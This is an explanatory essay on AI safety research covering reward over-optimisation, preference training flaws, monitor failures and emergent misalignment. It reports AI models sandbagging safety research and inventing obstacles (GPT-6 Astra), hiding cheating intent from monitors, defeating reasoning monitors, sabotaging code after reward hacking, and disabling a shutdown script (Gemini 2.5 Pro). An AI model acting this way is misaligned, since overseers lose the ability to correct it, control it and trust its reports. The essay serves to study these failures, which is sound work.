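A model that can't avoid one word in its reasoning would presumably struggle to keep up a false account of its plans, but it could still leave something out without trying to. Some models also have more control over their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. That fits the idea that models need to reason honestly to solve difficult problems, and it implies that monitoring their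 reasoning is a weaker safeguard on easy ones.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes a case of omission at OpenAI. The company's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research, compared with 16% when it was described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors raised no flag. When the reasoning did contain a sign, it was usually only a brief ethical doubt. One OpenAI researcher thought the model probably found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

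The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models before release for monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

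Reading the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. In one of the institute's simulations, which Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the work of GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records, and results from a simulation may not apply to ordinary use if the model recognises it as a test. Plausibly, the monitor accepted the other model's justifications, which it may have found unusually persuasive because the two models come from the same family. The institute could not compare it with another company's monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

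A developer can use both kinds of evidence. In the institute's simulation, flagging a record whenever either reading raised an alarm would have missed at most 19% of violations, but it would have required a second reading and produced more false alarms.

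## Which came first, the theory or the surprise

Theorists described some flaws in safety tools long before anyone measured them, and engineers found others by accident. Working out which came first for a given flaw means finding out when someone first explained how the underlying assumption could fail, when someone first measured the failure in a safety tool, whether the people who measured it cite the theory as their reason for looking, and what made developers change their practice.

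Dating the theory is the hardest part, because almost any failure looks predictable afterwards. Saying that banks sometimes fail does not predict the collapse of a particular bank. A fair rule is to count a theory as first only if a statement published before the failure was observed, when applied to the tool, gives both the condition for failure and the direction of the error. For example, Raheja and Pochhi argue that several failures of preference training come from "specific, predictable combinations of design choices". They wrote in 2026, after other researchers had observed those failures, so their analysis may explain the failures well but did not predict them.

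Each date given for a theory is also only the latest possible one, because there may be an older statement of the theory that later researchers never cited.

### Eight failures compared

| Failure | Earliest theory | First measurement in a safety tool | Did the theory prompt it? | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycles | Condorcet's paradox, 1785 | Dong and colleagues, and Chawla and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Little; most preference training still uses Bradley-Terry scores |
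| Borda aggregation | Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | The same paper | Yes | None that is clear |
| Systematic rater error | Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017 | A robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball, 2017 | No | OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after complaints in 2025 |
| Feature recovery by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Absorption, 2024; a proof about too few active entries, 2026 | Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, 2025 | No; the team expected better results | DeepMind gave this research lower priority |
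| Unreliable steering | Work on equivalent vectors and curved paths, 2026 | Braun, 2025 | No; it came later | None that is clear |
| Probes on long inputs | A simple calculation, published with the measurement | Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | No | Google and Anthropic changed how their probes combine scores |
| Shared monitor errors | Eckhardt and Lee, 1985 | Kim and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues, 2025 | Unclear | None that is clear |
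| Penalised reasoning | Goodhart's law, in general terms; Baum, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Unclear | Google advises against such penalties |

Condorcet's paradox applies to any method that pools majority choices, so a developer could have derived the problem of preference cycles before building any reward model. The Borda theorem appeared with its own experiment. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of rater in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three responses, not just choices between two.

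OpenAI's researchers knew the theory of systematic rater error well before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions the robot hand and cites Armstrong and Mindermann on the mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want, a source of error that its experiments leave out. Knowing the general problem evidently did not lead the company to test for flattery.

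The entry for sparse autoencoders is debatable. The 2024 account of absorption explains why a dictionary entry can stay inactive when its concept is present, but it doesn't imply that a classifier built on such entries would do worse on unfamiliar prompts. The 2026 work on steering offers possible explanations for Braun's results, none confirmed. Cunningham and colleagues seem to have discovered through testing the fault in averaging probes.

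Eckhardt and Lee published their formula 40 years before anyone measured the mistakes that language models share. It covers any two checks for which the same cases are hard, so it applies to language models.

Before Google penalised a model's reasoning by accident, OpenAI had done so in a study. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that researchers penalised the reasoning model o3-mini for expressing an intent to cheat, and that the model kept cheating but stopped expressing that intent.

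### Reward over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is usually stated as: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the idea in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. AI safety researchers applied it to their own field years before anyone measured it carefully in a reward model. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) discusses what Eliezer Yudkowsky had called Goodhart's curse, in which whoever picks the option with the highest measured value tends to pick one that the measure overrates.

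In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several versions of Goodhart's law. In the regressional version, a score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves with the same variance, a response that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point above it in true quality. Choosing responses with higher scores then improves quality by less than the difference in scores, but it doesn't lower quality on average.

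The extremal version can do harm. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to favour length, and the language model writes longer and longer answers until the extra length makes them worse. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published curves from toy environments showing true value rising and then falling, so theorists had described the direction of the error in advance.

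Gao and colleagues presented their 2022 experiments as a measurement of Goodhart's law. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

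They measured how far the model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

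reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses.

Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked it at 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well. This was an advance prediction, but it came from a fitted curve rather than a theory. The researchers had chosen their formulas by trying out different forms. They knew from Goodhart's law what to look for, but they could find out how much optimisation was too much only by measuring.

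The experiments also cast doubt on the usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger proxies did reduce the decline in the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score. The paper calls the good fit somewhat surprising, even though the formula was already well known.

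### When a limit on drift stops working

Theory later came before measurement again. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that a drift penalty's protection against errors in the reward depends on whether those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

Suppose the original model's rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, with probability 1/t² of exceeding t. A new model could get such a reward with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, yet the KL divergence between the two models is only 0.08 if t is 1,000, and 0.00015 if t is a million. The new model can therefore get a high average reward from very rare, vastly overrated responses while staying close to the original, and its true usefulness need not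 improve.

If the original probability were e^(−t), a light tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps improving the results. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

They then examined two reward models by scoring random text and, for one of them, ordinary chatbot responses. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one model would score too highly, but the sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore did not seem to pose the danger described by the theory, but Kwa and colleagues think future sources of reward may, since heavy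 tails are common elsewhere.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare response much more likely. In the heavy-tailed example, a Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 4.6 whether t is 1,000 or a million, so the model could no longer get its extra reward with almost no penalty. The paper proves that such a penalty keeps the reward bounded for a class of tails somewhat thinner than the one in the example.

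The most recent measurements concern the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K responses, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M. The possible gain therefore grows roughly as

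√min(log M, K)

Letting K grow beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. As in earlier work, the gold model stood in for people. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, which excludes heavy tails. It also puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

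### Preferred answers that become less likely

People who train a model to prefer one answer to another expect the preferred answer to become more likely. With DPO it often becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as an answer with the opposite meaning. The paper found the catastrophic form even when a model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

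*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the fall in the probability of chosen answers during training also occurs on test data, and cites several groups that had linked it to the similarity between chosen and rejected answers. Pairs of similar answers are common because of how developers generate preference data.

The observations came before the theory. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the effect in six Llama models, where the scores of the chosen and rejected answers each sometimes rose and sometimes fell during training. They describe these results as puzzling and say that a theory is needed.

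Their main theorem shows that if training had reached a well-behaved minimum of the loss, adding one more comparison with a very small weight moves the gap between the two scores in the right direction. There is no such guarantee for the chosen answer's own score. Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, v and w, and that the chosen answer scores v while the rejected answer scores 2v + w. The quickest way to widen the gap in the chosen answer's favor is to lower both parameters equally. Lowering each by 0.1 reduces the chosen answer's score by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.3, which widens the gap by 0.2.

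In general, a small training step raises the chosen answer's score only if the change that widens the gap also favours that answer by itself. Bareilles and colleagues give conditions that would guarantee that the scores move as expected at the minimum of the loss, but consider them very unlikely to hold for language models, which have an enormous number of possible answers. Their theory explains why the expected behaviour isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't predict when that behaviour will fail, and they admit that it doesn't capture the particular score changes they observed.

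In hindsight, developers could have predicted this failure from the DPO formula, because the loss depends only on the gap. But knowing the formula had not led them to expect it, and researchers published it after noticing it in trained models.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Developers who fine-tune a model for one task usually assume that its behaviour on unrelated tasks will stay much the same. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first published in February 2025, that contradicted this assumption.

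Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with a husband consider hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

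Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class, and the effect did not appear. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to imply. Models without any safety training also showed the effect, which rules out a quirk of that training as the cause.

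Betley and colleagues write that the findings surprised even researchers in the field. The referees disagreed about this in Nature's *Peer Review File*. One called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards people very surprising. Another argued that it was unsurprising because Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, so narrow training could plausibly switch refusal off everywhere. The comparison with the compliant models counts against this explanation, because they accepted harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

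Supporters of simulator theory make a stronger claim to have foreseen the result. The theory, which a writer known as Janus set out in 2022, is that a model trained to predict text learns to imitate the kinds of people who write it. Someone who keeps slipping security flaws into other people's code might be a spy, a teacher preparing exercises or a malicious troll. Training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate each of them, and the troll would also behave badly in a conversation about dinner parties. The theory also accounts for the classroom comparison, because a legitimate request explains the flaws without malice.

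This explanation is plausible, and more than a year earlier at least one supporter had warned that rewarding a model for fooling raters could bring out manipulative characters it had learned from human text. But that warning was not about flawed code. The theory also doesn't determine how likely each character is, so it would have been compatible with a model that imitated a spy and behaved impeccably outside its coding work. Its supporters concede that none of them ran the experiment first. By the rule set out above, the surprise came before the theory.

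The surprise soon became a testable hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tests whether ordinary training could have a similar effect if a model learns to cheat. Researchers further trained a model on text, 1% of which described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program before the tests run so that it appears to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed these tricks and had been used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7.

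As the model learned to cheat, its misalignment rose on every evaluation. It hid its goals, cooperated with simulated hackers and tried to sabotage the research project's own code. In runs where the researchers prevented cheating, misalignment stayed at zero. Standard RLHF made the model look well behaved in simple chats but not when it acted as an agent.

One remedy closely resembles the classroom comparison. When researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. This practical safeguard came within nine months of the puzzling control result. Wang and colleagues studied the mechanism with sparse autoencoders and found a "toxic persona" feature that grows stronger when training causes broad misalignment, which fits the idea that the model takes on a character.

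### How the cases sort

| Order of events | Cases |
|---|---|
| Theory first and heeded | Reward over-optimisation |
| Theory first and mostly ignored | Preference cycles, Borda aggregation, shared monitor errors |
| Surprise or measurement first, explanation later | SAE feature recovery, unreliable steering, probes on long inputs, penalised reasoning, preferred answers that become less likely, emergent misalignment |
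| Independent discovery | Systematic rater error |

Reward over-optimisation counts as a warning that was heeded, because researchers set out to measure it and developers limit drift partly to contain it. Systematic rater error counts as an independent discovery, because the impossibility proof and the robot hand example appeared in the same year and neither depended on the other. Developers then mostly ignored the theory until users complained about GPT-4o.

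The neglected theories came from voting and software reliability, fields that machine-learning engineers have little reason to study. Developers changed their practice most visibly after a failure in their own tools, as with probes and sycophancy. A measured failure may persuade people more than a theorem does. Another possible explanation is that probes were easy to repair, whereas replacing the Bradley-Terry model would require new data and new training methods.

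Eleven cases are too few to establish which order is more common. Excluding the independent discovery, the surprise came first in six of ten. If both orders were equally likely, the surprise would come first in six or more of ten cases 38% of the time. The cases also overlap, since several concern the same kind of preference training.

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a prediction. If general warnings were enough, Goodhart's law would qualify for penalised reasoning, simulator theory for emergent misalignment, and the 2024 account of absorption for sparse autoencoders. Theory would then come first in seven cases and surprise in only three.

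The selection is also biased, because every case is a failure that somebody noticed and wrote about. When a designer avoids a flaw because of a theory, there is no failure to measure, so the sample probably understates how often people heed theory. It also omits flaws that neither theory nor testing has revealed.

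## Whether a flaw can be noticed without theory

Every test depends on some idea of what to look for, so in a loose sense noticing any flaw takes theory. The practical question is whether it takes upstream theory or only common sense and some knowledge of how people use the tool. That depends mostly on where the flaw leaves evidence. Some flaws lower a tool's score on an ordinary test. Others leave the score high, and developers notice them only by running the same test on something that ought to fail it. A third kind can't show in the tool's own data, because several different answers fit those data equally well.

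### Flaws that lower an ordinary score

When Kramár and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with public code, the averaging probe missed 99% of them, and no one needed a theory to see that something was wrong.

The same prompts exposed a failure with a different cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that classifies prompts by following a written instruction, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. It doesn't average a score over tokens, so the arithmetic that explains the probe's failure would not have predicted this one, which shows that a good test can reveal faults nobody has a theory about.

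The test did require security experts to label the attacks. In live traffic, a missed attack looks like a harmless prompt, so the probe could have failed for months without anyone noticing. Someone also had to think of varying the length. Ten prompt properties with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and a theory of how the probe works can show which few are worth testing.

### Flaws that show only against a baseline

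An interpretability score of 0.90 for a sparse autoencoder looks less impressive when a partly random one has scored 0.87. The partly random autoencoder works like a placebo, because a score that measures what training has achieved should fall when training has achieved nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, as a baseline for comparison, called a null model. Sparse autoencoders trained on these models' activations still got interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for a fully trained model.

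Interpreting that result takes more theory than obtaining it. The paper notes that a random network may preserve or amplify sparse structure already present in its input. If so, the dictionary entries could correctly describe the text, and the score would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

Theory can also suggest a better baseline. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder's loss levels off early in training, while its directions are still close to their random starting values. This reminded them of "lazy training", an idea from neural network theory in which small adjustments produce most of the improvement, so they tested a version whose directions had to stay near their starting values.

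Some newer measures pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations on image data. One existing measure gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. The paper's own measures clearly separated the trained autoencoders from the rest. But they rely on labelled concepts, so someone has to decide in advance which concepts matter, and the network may use others.

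Tests of transitivity need the most theory, because the prediction they check comes from the theory itself. If every response has one score, the gaps between scores must add up. Singh and Davidov show how many independent checks of this a connected set of comparisons contains:

checks = number of different pairs compared − (number of responses − 1)

Comparing three responses in all three pairs provides one check, and comparing four in all six pairs provides three. A developer looking only for bad answers would have no reason to run such a test.

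### Flaws that the tool's own data cannot reveal

With only two responses to a prompt, the number of checks is zero, however many people judge the pair.

John Stuart Mill described the general problem in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his warning that a hypothesis is not probably true just because it accounts for everything known, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes do so about equally well.

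Developers can sometimes discover such a flaw by experiment. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed produces a noticeably different dictionary, which suggests that the data don't determine a single answer. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the data do determine one. In the example of the shopper's receipts, a program that always split the total evenly between the bread and the milk would give the same price for bread on every run, even if that price were wrong.

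A developer needs a proof to know that no test on the existing data would work, because even after many failed attempts the next one might succeed. Such proofs sometimes exist before anyone applies them to a tool. Korznikov and colleagues point out that work on dictionary learning from 2012 to 2015 already gave reason to expect that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovering the true features.

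### How firm the division is

These groups describe the available evidence more than the flaws themselves, and a flaw can change groups when a developer collects different data.

| Flaw | Evidence that hides it | Evidence that reveals it | What someone had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe averages away short attacks | Short test prompts, or unlabelled traffic | Labelled long prompts | People paste in whole codebases |
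| A score does not depend on what training achieved | Scores for trained autoencoders alone | Scores for partly random ones | A measure of learning should fall without learning |
| Preferences fit no single scale | One pair of responses per prompt | All three pairs among three responses | Gaps between scores must add up |
| Raters favour a confident tone | Any number of their choices | Answers that someone has checked | Raters can be wrong in a consistent direction |
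| A minority cares much more than the majority | Pooled choices between pairs | Ratings of strength on a common scale | Choices do not fix average utility |

A flaw that is invisible in a tool's own data may still become obvious in use. Comparisons alone could not show that raters were rewarding flattery, but users of GPT-4o complained about the flattery within days. Complaints are not a dependable substitute for theory, though. A poor student who uses the chatbot for college applicants and never hears about the Pell Grant would not know to complain.

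### What a test result means

Philosophers of science have long argued about how far observation depends on theory. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson held that people's concepts shape what they observe. Lund writes in *Can Frames Solve the Problem of Theory-Laden Observation?* that the book decisively influenced Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn argued that scientists who adopt a new framework come to see the same data differently.

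The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) applies Hanson's point to instruments. Anyone who takes a patient's temperature relies on claims about how thermometers work. If those claims are false, the reading is useless, whether or not the person has ever thought about them. The entry adds that relying on such claims does no harm if they are true, and that without them nobody could recognise a number in a notebook as a temperature.

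A theory can make a number look meaningful, as the use of sparse autoencoders shows. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. To someone who believes that an autoencoder's dictionary lists the network's features, a smaller error seems to mean a more accurate description of the network. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), the team says it is unclear what a lower but still imperfect error means, and that it learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work.

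The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment tests a hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. For example, Anthropic's tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rate of misalignment rose to about 8% when researchers steered the model by subtracting a vector for recognising tests. If the rate had stayed at zero, the hypothesis that recognition mattered could have been wrong, or the researchers could have chosen the wrong vector, layer or steering strength.

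Researchers can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, as Google did when it compared two linear probes. This is harder with steering, because checking whether a vector points in the right direction usually means assuming the concept has a single direction.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2004) argues that a test result is good evidence that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error had it existed. She calls such a test severe. Mayo (2025) connects this idea to the current crisis in statistics, in which flexible methods let researchers find impressive but spurious effects.

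A developer who wants to know whether a monitor is lenient towards its own work could test it on 30 faulty programs that it wrote, left in their original conversations. Faulty programs by another model would not provide a severe test, because a monitor that was lenient only towards its own work would flag those too. If the monitor flags all 30 of its own programs, that is good evidence that it does not miss 10% of such faults, since a monitor that did would have a 96% chance of missing at least one. For a monitor that missed 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The calculation is easy, but the developer must suspect leniency before choosing the programs.

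### The case for building, testing and fixing

Many developers think they can find and repair flaws as they go. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, commits the company to "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI reasons that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to study the current one. It adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

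In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist gives a more pessimistic reason for relying on experiments. Pachocki (2026) writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and that one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers' ability to check their alignment techniques is therefore arguably more important than the techniques themselves. Pachocki also warns that monitoring written reasoning, OpenAI's main method of checking, is becoming less reliable, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns in AI development will become common.

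OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of the method. During limited internal use, a model designed to work for very long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Because the replay used situations OpenAI had already seen, it is good evidence that the company fixed those problems but weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

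Several early reasoning models cheated on tests or deceived people, and in 2025 Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote an internal memo about the danger. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike says the memo's worry proved excessive and finds this encouraging. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, fairly simple additions to the training data and prompts almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour by agents.

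By August 2026, Anthropic had used AI agents to develop and test remedies for ten alignment failures. In the deception experiments, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. These results strongly support iterating on failures that a developer can already measure.

### The case for working things out first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about human extinction, published a reply to OpenAI's 2025 statement in a series of personal essays. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that a company can learn from evidence without continuing to build more powerful systems. People can test a theory against what they have already observed and then use it to make predictions. Being scientifically honest doesn't require anyone to run an experiment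 that is likely to kill everyone.

The essay also says that a company should have to show its system is safe, instead of waiting for critics to show it is dangerous. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a similar concern, arguing that the statement subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

A second argument for theory is that feedback is poor on abstract questions. A developer can count missed attacks, but there is no agreed way to measure how honest a model is, so an experimenter may raise a model's score without making it more honest. Leike's own account gives this argument some support, since Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear success criteria and didn't know why. Leike also expects current methods to change once models do things that people can't understand. Improvement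 would then be like raising a score that developers can't inspect or fully trust.

Experimenters can reply that some abstract questions become measurable with enough ingenuity. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to discover it. This measures whether people can understand what a model is pursuing, but it is less clear how much success would show about a goal that nobody had planted.

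The sharpest disagreement is over whether there will be time to learn from mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough. It also quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and recover, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. On his view, developers can usually repair a flaw they missed, whereas Yudkowsky's fear implies that the first clear evidence of the most important flaw may come too late to use.

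Repeated testing can also make the remaining flaws harder to see. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and a developer's tests can detect 80 of them. After the developer fixes those 80, the model passes every test, although 20 flaws remain. The perfect score is evidence that the developer has fixed the flaws the tests can detect.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the risk of rare failures without having to observe one. Testing can easily miss them. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, yet a popular product could have a million conversations in minutes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which presents one ARC researcher's view and not the organisation's, describes the plan. Researchers would record the structure a model acquires during training, use it to calculate how often the model would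 do something catastrophic, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. At no stage would they assume that the model's unobserved behaviour resembles what they have already seen.

The essay illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose a researcher checks 100 at random and finds that 60 do. Someone relying on the sample would estimate 60%. ARC's approach starts by presuming that the share is about half and that the result for one number is no evidence about another. The 100 results then barely move the estimate from 50%, which is very close to the true share.

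ARC's researcher acknowledges that this estimate could be terrible if the starting presumptions were wrong. The approach therefore replaces an assumption about unseen cases with assumptions about structure. For a simple type of network with random weights, ARC can estimate the average output more efficiently than by sampling. But the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using structure, and continued failure would be a huge red flag, according to the essay.

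### Theory as a source of error

Some of the faulty assumptions came from theory. The single scale of value in reward models comes from a theory of choice, and researchers built sparse autoencoders on the hypothesis that activations are sums of sparse features. DeepMind's team expected too much of classifiers built from interpretable features. An engineer with no opinion about features might have used a linear probe and got better results.

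Theorists can also raise alarms about violations that do little harm. A proof that a method can fail doesn't show how often it will. For example, heavy-tailed errors would make the usual limit on a model's drift ineffective, but the reward models researchers examined mostly appeared to have light tails. The difference between Thurstone's bell curve and the logistic formula hardly matters in practice. A developer who tried to repair every assumption that theorists have criticised would have little time to look for the faults that hurt users.

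Simple methods have settled some questions with almost no theory. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

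These are good reasons to distrust a theory that nobody has tested, but weaker reasons to do without theory. A developer who has never heard of Thurstone still relies on the assumption of a single scale when using a reward model's score, just as a nurse relies on the physics of thermometers. Ignoring the theory leaves the assumption in place and makes it harder to see when it might fail.

False alarms can also lead to useful measurements. Without the theorem about heavy tails, researchers would have had little reason to examine the tails of reward models or to check again when the source of reward changes.

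Baselines and simple tests are usually the easiest place to start, but they can't show a developer which data are missing. Suppose a developer has the budget for 300,000 comparisons. If they collect one pair for each of 300,000 prompts, they can't check whether preferences fit a single scale. With the same number of comparisons, they could collect all three pairs among three responses to each of 100,000 prompts. That would give them 100,000 checks, though each is noisy if only one person judges each pair.
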